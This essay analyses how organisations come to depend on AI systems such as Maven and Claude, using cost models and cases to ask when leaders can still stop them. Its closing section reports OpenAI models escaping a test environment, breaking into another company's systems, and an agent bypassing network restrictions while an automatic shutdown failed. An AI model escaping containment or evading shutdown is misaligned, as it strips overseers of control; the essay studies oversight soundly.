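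Other trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, people who asked for explanations or hints tended to do better than those who asked for finished answers.

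This suggests that an organisation has some choice about whether its newcomers learn. But helping them learn conflicts with its reason for buying the system. A command that adopts AI so that fewer officers can plan more convoys wants finished plans from it, and an officer who keeps asking it for explanations will look slow.

### What Maven has replaced

These experiments measure individual skill. Maven provides some evidence about tools and procedures, though less than its size might suggest. Stanley said in a speech that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, but the report in ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade news site, doesn't name them. It also doesn't specify whether the department deleted the old systems or left them running somewhere, which greatly affects how easily anyone could go back to them.

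In June 2026 trainers went to Puerto Rico to help an Army unit, the 166th Regional Support Group, move to Maven from an older system called the Command Post Computing Environment, according to DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service. The older system displays the positions of friendly and enemy forces, and it runs on stacks of servers and specialised equipment that a command post has to house. Maven requires only a user licence. The Army presents this as an improvement, and it surely is for a unit that has to pack up and move. But the unit then needs the network and a distant data centre, whereas a server in the command post can in principle keep working when the link to the outside fails.

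Twelve soldiers took the training, which included learning to build their own applications. Maven therefore creates skills as well as displacing them, but the new skills are in using Maven and would be little help to anyone who had to work without it. The trainers also copied the dashboards of the unit that the group was about to replace, which DVIDS says put the newcomers months ahead of schedule. The newcomers saved this time because they did not have to work out for themselves what information they needed and where to find it. Staff who skip that work may find it harder to assemble the same information by other means.

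The Marines' case is the easiest to reverse. Terrill reports that the Corps replaced its manual process for filing situation reports, in which units describe their current situation to headquarters, with a Maven application. Any officer can still write such a report by hand or read it over a radio. Headquarters would have more difficulty, because someone there would have to take down hundreds of reports and combine them into a single overview, as the application now does.

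All this shows that Maven has displaced other ways of working, but not that the forces have lost the ability to return to them. Similarly, the Army tested a 20-person targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but that does not mean it abolished the posts in larger cells. If it did rely on cells of that size, losing the software would be a severe problem, because twenty people working at their predecessors' pace would do a hundredth of the work they did with it.

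An organisation can also become dependent on a system while keeping its ability to work without it. If the US military had kept all its analysts, old programs and skills when it adopted Maven, giving up the system would still have cut its output from 1,000 targets a day to 100, on CSIS's figures for the first day of the Iran war. A commander may at first regard the extra 900 targets as a bonus, but once his war plan assumes them, he needs the system as much as if he had dismissed his staff. The argument therefore relies less on premise 2, because stopping can become more harmful even where the fallback survives intact.

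### Two systems without AI

The F-35 fighter depends on an older piece of logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), to manage its missions, maintenance and training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) that wrong or missing data sometimes led ALIS to ground aircraft that were ready to fly. GAO's testimony to Congress, *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), added that users at all five locations its auditors visited complained of frequent errors in electronic parts records.

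F-35 maintainers responded by collecting the information themselves, some of it in Excel spreadsheets, according to GAO's blog post *The F-35*. Bloomberg's *F-35's $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says* reports that crews at one base estimated this took them 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. If a full-time post is 2,000 hours a year, that is equivalent to two and a half to five people working full time on what the software should have done.

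The maintainers could work around ALIS partly because they had the aircraft in front of them, so if the software listed a part as missing, someone could go and look. The supply command's officers can't see into a depot forty kilometres away, so they have no independent way to correct the system's figures quickly. The maintainers also had constant practice, because the software was so often wrong. Bainbridge had made the same point about plants where alarms go off all day, whose operators learn to control the process as part of their normal work. A better version of ALIS would have saved the crews thousands of hours, but it would also have left them less able to manage without it.

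ALIS kept running throughout, so the spreadsheets corrected its errors but never had to replace it entirely. GAO considered the spreadsheets risky because someone tracking safety data by hand could overlook something critical.

Change Healthcare, which belongs to the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 criminals attacked it with ransomware, and it took its systems offline, which stopped the whole service. Hospital billing staff still knew how to prepare a claim, but many hospitals lacked another route to the insurers. Rival companies offered the same service, but to switch, a hospital had to connect its software to the new company and register with insurers again. Some hospitals sent claims by post or typed them into insurers' websites one at a time. The disruption lasted for weeks, and UnitedHealth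 lent money to hospitals and clinics that were not getting paid.

The hospitals kept their staff and skills, but losing the connections was enough to stop much of their work. Their experience supports the claim that tools and procedures can take longer to replace than people. It also shows that an organisation may not have a substitute even when a competitor exists. A hospital that had already set up a second connection could switch far sooner than one that started looking for one on the day of the attack.

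Neither case involved a system with much discretion, so they leave open whether such software gains any authority over its users.

### When lost skills matter

People have been losing skills to machines for centuries, mostly without regret. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly in their heads, but people don't generally regard this as a loss of control to calculators. The best available substitute for a system is often something other than the old manual method. If a firm's payroll program fails, for example, the firm buys another one.

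This objection is right when another system can take over before much harm is done and the lost skill had no use apart from doing the job. Shen and Tamkin accept it for part of programming. They expect that remembering the exact syntax of commands will matter less as AI improves, but that people will still need to read code and find errors because they have to check what the AI produces. Similarly, the officers at the supply command could safely forget how to draw up a convoy timetable, as long as they could still recognise a plan that would leave a brigade without fuel.

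People who stop doing the work may lose the judgement needed to check it. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback on the results. Shen and Tamkin's trial fits this, because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, had to fix them alone, and later did better at finding errors in the quiz. That is one short experiment, and senior officers in many fields judge work they no longer do, though most of them did it earlier in their careers. An officer who has only ever approved convoy plans may find it much harder to spot a bad one.

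An army should arguably cope with a failed computer better than a hospital does, because it expects to lose equipment. Enemies jam radios and bomb headquarters, so soldiers train with maps and compasses. This argument is plausible for losses that are brief and local. A platoon whose tablet dies can navigate by map and compass, and a brigade that loses contact with its headquarters can act on its last orders while the units around it carry on as normal.

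Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay by someone who took part in Pentagon war games about a decade earlier, casts doubt on whether American forces have kept enough of the ability to work without the system. It argues that they have valued speed above resilience for decades, and it mentions the decline of navigation skills among soldiers who carry GPS. The essay recommends that the forces retire mature stand-alone systems more slowly and train staff to work with degraded communications. It is an opinion piece with little data, so it doesn't establish how well prepared the forces are. But it usefully points out that a fault in shared software can appear across a whole force at once, leaving no neighbouring unit able to step in, whereas a human traitor can do harm only in one place.

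Training for lost equipment also restores only skill. A staff of twenty would still be too small to do the work of two thousand, and would still need records to know how much fuel is in a depot. Such training therefore helps small units in the field more than the headquarters and supply commands behind them, which mostly keep track of things they cannot see. Those commands could work without the system only if they had practised with the staff and records they would actually have after losing it.

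## What it costs to stop a system

Premise 3 is that leaders whose organisation no longer has a fallback will consider the losses from stopping the system too great. To test this premise, we need to examine what makes one party depend on another.

The sociologist Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B provides and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. He took into account the drawbacks of using the alternatives, so a substitute that takes months to set up reduces dependence only a little. For example, a home builder depends heavily on a lender if he badly wants the house and no one else will lend to him.

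Emerson defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and he held that this power equals A's dependence on B. The power is only potential and becomes visible when B demands something that A would rather not give, so two parties can get on well for years without anyone noticing how much power one has over the other.

Emerson's equation describes people or groups, so it applies directly to an army and its contractor. Software makes no demands in his sense, but his idea of resistance still applies. A commander resists a system by overruling or stopping it, and the more he depends on it, the more bad performance he will tolerate before doing so. He also has less to bargain with than he would with a contractor, because the army can threaten to withhold a contractor's money but has nothing to withhold from the software.

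It is easy to mistake frequent use, trust or contractual lock-in for dependence, but any of the four can exist without the others:

- **Frequent use.** A dispatcher looks at a free weather site forty times a day. She doesn't much trust it, and five other sites would do as well.
- **Trust.** An engineer consults a free load calculator twice a year and accepts its answer unchecked, though he could work it out from tables in an afternoon.
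- **Lock-in.** A headquarters has three years left to pay on a planning tool that its staff dislike and never open. Leaving would cost it money but none of its work.
- **Dependence.** Once a month a port runs an old program to produce the customs file for dangerous cargo. The staff check every line because the program makes mistakes, and they have no contract because its maker has closed. But customs will accept no other format, so without the program the ships have to wait.

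### The same switch, five years apart

Suppose the supply command has just adopted its system and still has its clerks. Stopping the system would reduce output by 10 per cent for two weeks, a loss of 0.2 weeks' output (0.1 × 2). Five years later, the clerks have gone and the ledgers are out of date. Stopping the system would now reduce output by 70 per cent for 20 weeks, a loss of 14 weeks' output (0.7 × 20).

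Suppose also that a fault would make the system send half of all supplies to the wrong places for 40 weeks before anyone could replace it. Leaving a faulty system running would then lose 20 weeks' output. By the rule *p* > *C/H*, the commander should at first stop the system if he thinks a fault is more than 1 per cent likely (0.2/20). Five years later, he should stop it only if he thinks a fault is more than 70 per cent likely (14/20).

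If his officers bring him evidence that makes a fault 30 per cent likely, he can expect to lose six weeks' output (0.3 × 20) by leaving the system running on either date. Early on he stops it, because he would lose only 0.2 weeks' output by doing so. Five years later he leaves it running, because stopping it would lose 14 weeks' output, eight more than he could expect to save. Both decisions are rational. The off switch has not changed, so an inspector who tested only the switch would conclude that the command had as much control as before.

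This is close to Emerson's equation. The commander will tolerate expected harm up to the amount he would lose by stopping the system, so his tolerance has grown from 0.2 to 14 weeks' output.

The output lost by stopping grew seventyfold because output fell seven times as far and the loss lasted ten times as long. If the command could recover in four weeks instead of 20, it would lose 2.8 weeks' output, and a 14 per cent suspicion would be enough to justify stopping. If recovery still took 20 weeks but output climbed steadily back to normal, instead of staying at 30 per cent until the end, the loss would halve to seven weeks' output and a 35 per cent suspicion would be enough.

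In a war, supplies are worth more during the fighting than afterwards, which these sums leave out. Suppose the fighting will last another 20 weeks and supplies are worth twice as much in that time. The whole cost of stopping falls in those weeks, so it doubles to 28. Only half of the fault's harm falls in them, so the harm rises from 20 to 30. The commander now has to be 93 per cent sure of the fault to justify stopping the system. War makes stopping harder to justify because the whole cost comes during the fighting, while some of the fault's harm comes later.

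### Why leaders hold back

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses a safety engineering method that models an organisation as a controller, which sends commands to a process and receives information about its state. Accidents can happen when the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives an unnecessary one, or gets the timing or duration wrong. According to the paper, one reason for failing to give a necessary command is that the people in charge know they should take a system offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to because they depend on it.

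The paper describes four forms of this dependence. It is economic when an organisation relies on the system for revenue or a competitive advantage, and operational when stopping would disrupt essential services. It is political when powerful people have invested in AI and resist limits on it. It is psychological when decision-makers have staked money and reputation on a project and so find it hard to admit that the project has gone wrong.

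The organisation bears the economic and operational losses from stopping a system, so they belong in the calculation above. The political and psychological losses fall mainly on its leaders. A commander who had championed the system might refuse to stop it even when a fault was 90 per cent likely and his command would gain from stopping. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish him from a commander who refused because he no longer had the clerks to do the work without it, since both would give disruption as their reason. Appointing a successor with no stake in the project would remove the problem of pride immediately, but it would not bring back the clerks.

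The paper gives a hypothetical example of an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The agent makes errors, but its overseers rely on it so heavily that they keep using its output and never fix the cause. The paper is a checklist of possible causes and doesn't estimate how common each one is. It also analyses only one group of controllers and leaves out most of the management above them, where much of the political pressure would come from.

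The paper adds that control often degrades long before anything fails, because organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong. It recommends regular audits to catch this. An audit of the supply command would have to estimate how much the command depends on the system, as well as test the off switch.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also describe organisations that have the authority to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. They ask "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. This is the right question, but the answer is seldom a plain yes or no. The supply command could reverse its delegation on both dates, but it would lose 0.2 weeks' output on one and 14 weeks' output on the other.

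According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the capacity to intervene depends on six things: whether people can locate the dangerous process, observe what it does and isolate it; whether someone has effective authority to act; how far important functions depend on the system; and whether an independent fallback is available. A better off switch helps people isolate the process but does little for the other five. They give no data and no formula for combining the six.

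They don't consider the outcome inevitable, because fallback systems, retained expertise and tested switchover procedures can make a system easier to stop. They also distinguish dependence from the permanent loss of human influence, which is one of their main concerns. Some leaders accept the disruption of stopping a system, as the Pentagon did when it ordered Claude's removal.

### Why nobody stops it earlier

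The commander could have avoided all this by stopping or limiting the system while that was still easy. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people tend not to act that early. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people can see the harm, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

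*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, cars had become very hard to change. Collingridge's explanation was that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. In the supply command, brigades time their operations by the system's forecasts and depots arrange their shifts around its convoys, so stopping the system would force them all to change their plans.

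Collingridge's dilemma can be understood as a question of whether evidence of a fault will emerge before the system becomes too costly to stop. The table adds invented figures to the earlier example.

| Time since adoption | Cost of stopping, in weeks' output | Suspicion needed to justify stopping | Suspicion the officers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just adopted | 0.2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Two years | 2 | 10% | 5% |
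| Five years | 14 | 70% | 40% |

The officers' suspicion rises eightyfold, but the commander would not be right to stop the system at any of these dates. Slightly different figures would change this. If his officers had been 15 per cent sure after two years, he should have stopped it then.

Croy makes a similar objection to Collingridge. He argues that many technologies are neither so new that people can't predict any of their effects nor so entrenched that everything people learn comes too late. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Similarly, an army that buys a platform several years after its allies can learn from the faults they found.

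*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the dilemma in its extreme form. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma, but the article judges the safety records of nuclear power and civil aviation to be remarkable successes. It largely credits several layers of protection in equipment, procedures and training. It also points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, which people can anticipate without fully understanding the technology.

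The cost of stopping a system is partly foreseeable, which weakens the excuse of ignorance. When the supply command adopts its system, anyone can see that the stock records will go out of date once nobody keeps them, even though nobody can say which fault will appear five years later. The commander could also ask every year how long it would take to go back to working without the system.

The person in charge might still decide to let the fallback lapse, because keeping it costs money. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover mistakes quickly and can fix them at little expense. Genus and Stirling explain that he also wanted to keep options open, for instance by relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones. Collingridge accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much flexibility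 to pay for without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, and Collingridge thought such predictions impossible for a new technology.

The supply command example shows why Croy's objection is strong. Suppose that keeping its clerks and ledgers ready would use up 2 per cent of output, or 5.2 weeks' output over five years. If a fault then appeared and the officers recognised it at once, stopping the system would lose 0.2 weeks' output instead of 14, a saving of 13.8. On these figures, the fallback is worth keeping only if a fault is more than about 38 per cent likely (5.2/13.8). A commander who thought a fault less likely could reasonably let the clerks go, so an organisation can become very dependent on a system through reasonable decisions. The commander would undervalue the clerks, however, if he forgot that they would also help in an outage or a cyberattack.

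### When the danger is very large

It is partly true that users would stop a system that could do something terrible, whatever they lost by doing so. If a fault would destroy 1,400 weeks' output instead of 20, the commander should stop the system, even after five years, if he thinks the chance of the fault is above 1 per cent (14/1,400). If he learned for certain that it was sending his convoy routes to the enemy, he would surely switch it off that day. Premise 3 is therefore weak for dangers that are both enormous and obvious.

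But when leaders hear of an enormous danger, its probability is usually small and nobody can estimate it well. If the commander should stop the system when the probability of disaster reaches 1 per cent, he needs to know whether it is nearer 0.1 or 2 per cent, and his officers probably can't tell him. He could stop the system at every serious warning, but most of the warnings would be false. Three shutdowns a year, each with a 20-week recovery, would take 60 weeks, which is longer than the year itself. Stopping can also be catastrophic, because an enemy may overrun a brigade that has no fuel. Since either choice could lead to disaster, the commander can't decide based on the size of the danger alone.

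He will naturally want to investigate first. Suppose the original fault, which would destroy 20 weeks' output over 40 weeks, is 30 per cent likely, and engineers can find out in four weeks whether it exists. If it does, waiting for them loses two weeks' output to the fault and then 14 to the shutdown, so the expected loss from waiting is 4.8 weeks' output (0.3 × 16). Stopping at once would lose 14, and never stopping would lose six on average. When the system was new, he would have done better to stop it before investigating, which would have lost 0.2 weeks' output, against an average of 0.66 for waiting. Dependence therefore gives him a good reason to demand proof before he stops the system, even though any fault continues in the meantime.

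The proof may then come too late. After 12 weeks the fault has destroyed six weeks' output and will destroy another 14 weeks' worth, exactly as much as he would lose by stopping the system. From then on he would do better to leave the system running, even if he were certain it was faulty. A four-month inquiry would therefore be useless to him, however good its findings. If the fault did its worst damage at the end, he would have longer to act. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that once people have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may prevent further damage but cannot undo what has already happened.

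The person who decides whether to stop a system may not be the one harmed if it keeps running. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of new technology tend to reach particular people immediately, while its harms are often delayed and spread across many. A general who stops the system will have to answer for next week's shortages, but if he leaves a fault alone, the harm will fall on scattered units over many months, and perhaps on his successor's record.

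Suppose a leader feels the whole loss from stopping a system but only a quarter of the harm from a fault. When the system is new, he will stop it once he sees a 4 per cent chance of a fault instead of 1 per cent, so his bias makes little difference. Five years later, stopping it would lose him 14 weeks' output, while his share of the harm prevented would be at most five weeks' output, so he will not stop it even with proof of a fault. If he felt less than a hundredth of the harm, he would not stop it even to prevent a loss of 1,400 weeks' output. Some leaders have the opposite incentive. A hospital manager who expects blame for an AI system's mistakes, but not for longer queues, may switch it off too soon.

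## Two organisations that stopped using AI they relied on

In 2026 two organisations stopped using AI that their staff worked with every day. If premise 3 is right, this should be hard to do. The Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from its military systems over about seven months. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice paused work with its most capable models.

### The dispute over Claude

Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to CSIS, Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to those networks through its own software. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy specific to government users, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract that July.

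The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over who should limit the model's use. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account from a court filing. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

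In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion.

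Some accounts date the ban to 27 February and others to 3 March, because it came in two steps. On 27 February, Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Trump gave all federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" to the department's systems, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most, by 2 September. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

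The Pentagon's main concern was that a company can train a model to refuse certain tasks under the company's own rules. Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract ruled out using Claude in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the Pentagon, wrote that it could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The worry is serious because a commander who learns of a restriction during an operation may have no time to find another tool.

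Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. The company had stated its restrictions openly, and a customer who disliked them could have bought a different model. Hegseth went further and applied a label that the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from Katsas's ruling, thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

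The sides disagree about what the restrictions were. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for managing battles or developing weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview. Those bans would be far broader than the two Anthropic describes and would affect much of what a defence contractor does. Michael may have had earlier terms in mind.

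The courts split because Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set one aside. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law applies to "any person" who might manipulate how a product works, and the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive. The Pentagon needed only one valid designation, so it could continue removing Claude.

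Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to grant a rehearing. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

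### What the removal cost

In March, soon after the order, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, some speaking anonymously, told Reuters they expected the removal to be slow and expensive. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. He also expected the department to lose productivity.

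One official said that staff were already using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand some jobs that Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. Programmers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and the agents they had built to sift through data. Maven contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Claude Code. Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of its software.

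Some staff therefore delayed the removal. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which would have added to the work of removing it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. In the supply command the general hesitated, but here the leaders gave the order and some of their subordinates delayed. They did not openly refuse, and one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

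Michael gave a much more positive account on 10 September, eight days after the deadline. He told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work in Maven, he said, had moved "months ago". He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. Brandi Vincent reports his remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

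Michael also said that one of the Pentagon's mistakes was being "solely reliant on one model". He considered this a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Reuters report covers the first weeks of the removal and Michael was speaking near its end. A contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Grok could be both faster and less consistent, and it may have improved over the summer. But neither account includes a measurement, and Michael did not quantify the work lost during the removal. Reuters relied on a small group of people who mostly liked Claude, and Michael was defending his own department's decision.

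If the work finished at the end of September, the removal took almost 30 weeks from the order of 6 March. That is four weeks over the deadline but well short of the 12 to 18 months that Saunders estimated. His estimate was for replacing one system with another, so it may not apply to a new model inside a platform that the military has already approved.

In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But in November, when CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and added that it was not using Claude for its supply chain either. His answer leaves room for other uses. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software, as a separate national security matter for the whole government to handle.

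Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, are more sceptical. They wrote in late October that the Pentagon was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems, and that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The reports they cite for the struggle date from March, so these cannot contradict what Michael said about September. Toh and Mullins make a stronger point when they say that the Pentagon may have left Anthropic without becoming less dependent on technology companies.

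### Replacing a model is easier than doing without one

Maven stayed in place throughout, and its users kept their maps and data feeds while Palantir changed the language model. The removal therefore shows how hard it is to change the supplier of one part. Working without AI would be much harder.

An invented example shows how much more speed a targeting cell could lose by giving up language models than by replacing Claude with another one. If language models make targeting five times faster, as the unnamed official estimated, a cell that gave them up would fall to 20 per cent of its former speed. If it switched to a model nine-tenths as good as Claude for its purposes, it would work at 90 per cent of its former speed once the new model was running. If the new model was better than Claude, as Michael says users found, the cell would eventually gain from the switch.

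The staff who went back to Excel came closest to working without AI. They could do this because their data also existed outside Claude, in a form another program could read. The supply command's officers could not. Reuters doesn't say how many people used Excel or how much longer their work took. Its report covers only a few tasks at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the Pentagon as a whole could have managed without a language model.

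One official told Vincent that with Claude on a home computer they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Bringing Claude back under the same restrictions would not remove most of that time difference.

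The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to comply with the order, even though Hegseth had determined that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The military went on using Claude in the Iran war after the ban. One expert told Reuters this was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool. It is the best evidence for premise 3 in this affair, because leaders who called the system a serious risk kept using it in a war.

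Another explanation is that the Pentagon feared Claude might one day refuse an important task, but had no evidence that Claude was corrupting its work every day. It could reasonably accept that risk for six more months even if stopping sooner would have been fairly easy. The Pentagon may also have had a legal reason to find the matter urgent, because Anthropic complains that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law normally requires.

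A phase-out can also be the best choice for an organisation that would lose too much by stopping at once. Five years after adoption, the supply command would lose 14 weeks' output if it stopped using its system. If it kept the system and a fault wasted half of all supplies for the 40 weeks before a replacement was ready, it would lose 20. Suppose the command could have the replacement ready in 26 weeks, about as long as the Pentagon allowed, by giving up half a week's output. A fault would then destroy 13 weeks' output (0.5 × 26) instead of 20, a saving of seven. Hurrying would therefore be worthwhile if a fault was more than about 7 per cent likely (0.5/7), whereas stopping at once would be worthwhile only if a fault was more than 70 per cent likely (14/20).

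A commander who can buy a good replacement can therefore start a phase-out on a suspicion much too weak to justify an immediate shutdown. But the faulty system stays in use for another six months, so a phase-out is no use if the system is sending his convoy routes to the enemy.

The market for models was unusually favourable to the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, all agreed to supply models for its classified networks. In Emerson's terms, these alternatives reduced Anthropic's power over the Pentagon. Anthropic insisted on its two restrictions, and the Pentagon chose to switch suppliers despite the disruption. Palantir would be in a stronger position in a similar dispute because it is Maven's only supplier.

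### OpenAI pauses its own models

OpenAI develops AI and uses it heavily. By June 2026, 98 per cent of its employees were using Codex agents, which write software and do other multi-step tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, cautions that all such figures come from OpenAI itself. By mid-August, the company's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing to run agents, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, 250 working days would cost more than $150,000, as much as many people's salaries. Neither figure proves that OpenAI depends on these agents.

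In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a safer, more limited way of running code, then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could restart, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

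OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On 18 August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run. It had also paused many jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems. Astra was a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

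OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing it used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

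Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reports. OpenAI never said when the slowdown started or when it expected to return to its usual pace, according to TechSpot. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much research it lost.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to trigger, so staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after they received an alert. The company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools. It said it would keep the pause until it had confirmed the repair and tested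 its defences further. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company also decided never to resume training the model involved.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the escape. But OpenAI decided on the wider pause some time after it stopped the first run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that decision to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted as little as six days.

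The models came back under tighter rules, with no internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

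### Work that could wait

OpenAI's pauses could have shown how well its staff worked without agents, but there is little sign that people took over the agents' work. OpenAI's August post describes engineers rebuilding systems and research falling behind, but doesn't mention researchers doing the agents' work by hand. Most of the paused work was training and testing the models themselves, which required running them. The September pause applied only to the most capable models, so staff could presumably still use weaker ones for jobs such as writing code.

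Research can usually wait, so if OpenAI runs an experiment 11 days late, it still gets the result, although a competitor may get there first. A brigade that receives its fuel 11 days late may already have lost the battle. Stopping would therefore harm the supply command far more than it harmed OpenAI, even if the two organisations used AI equally heavily.

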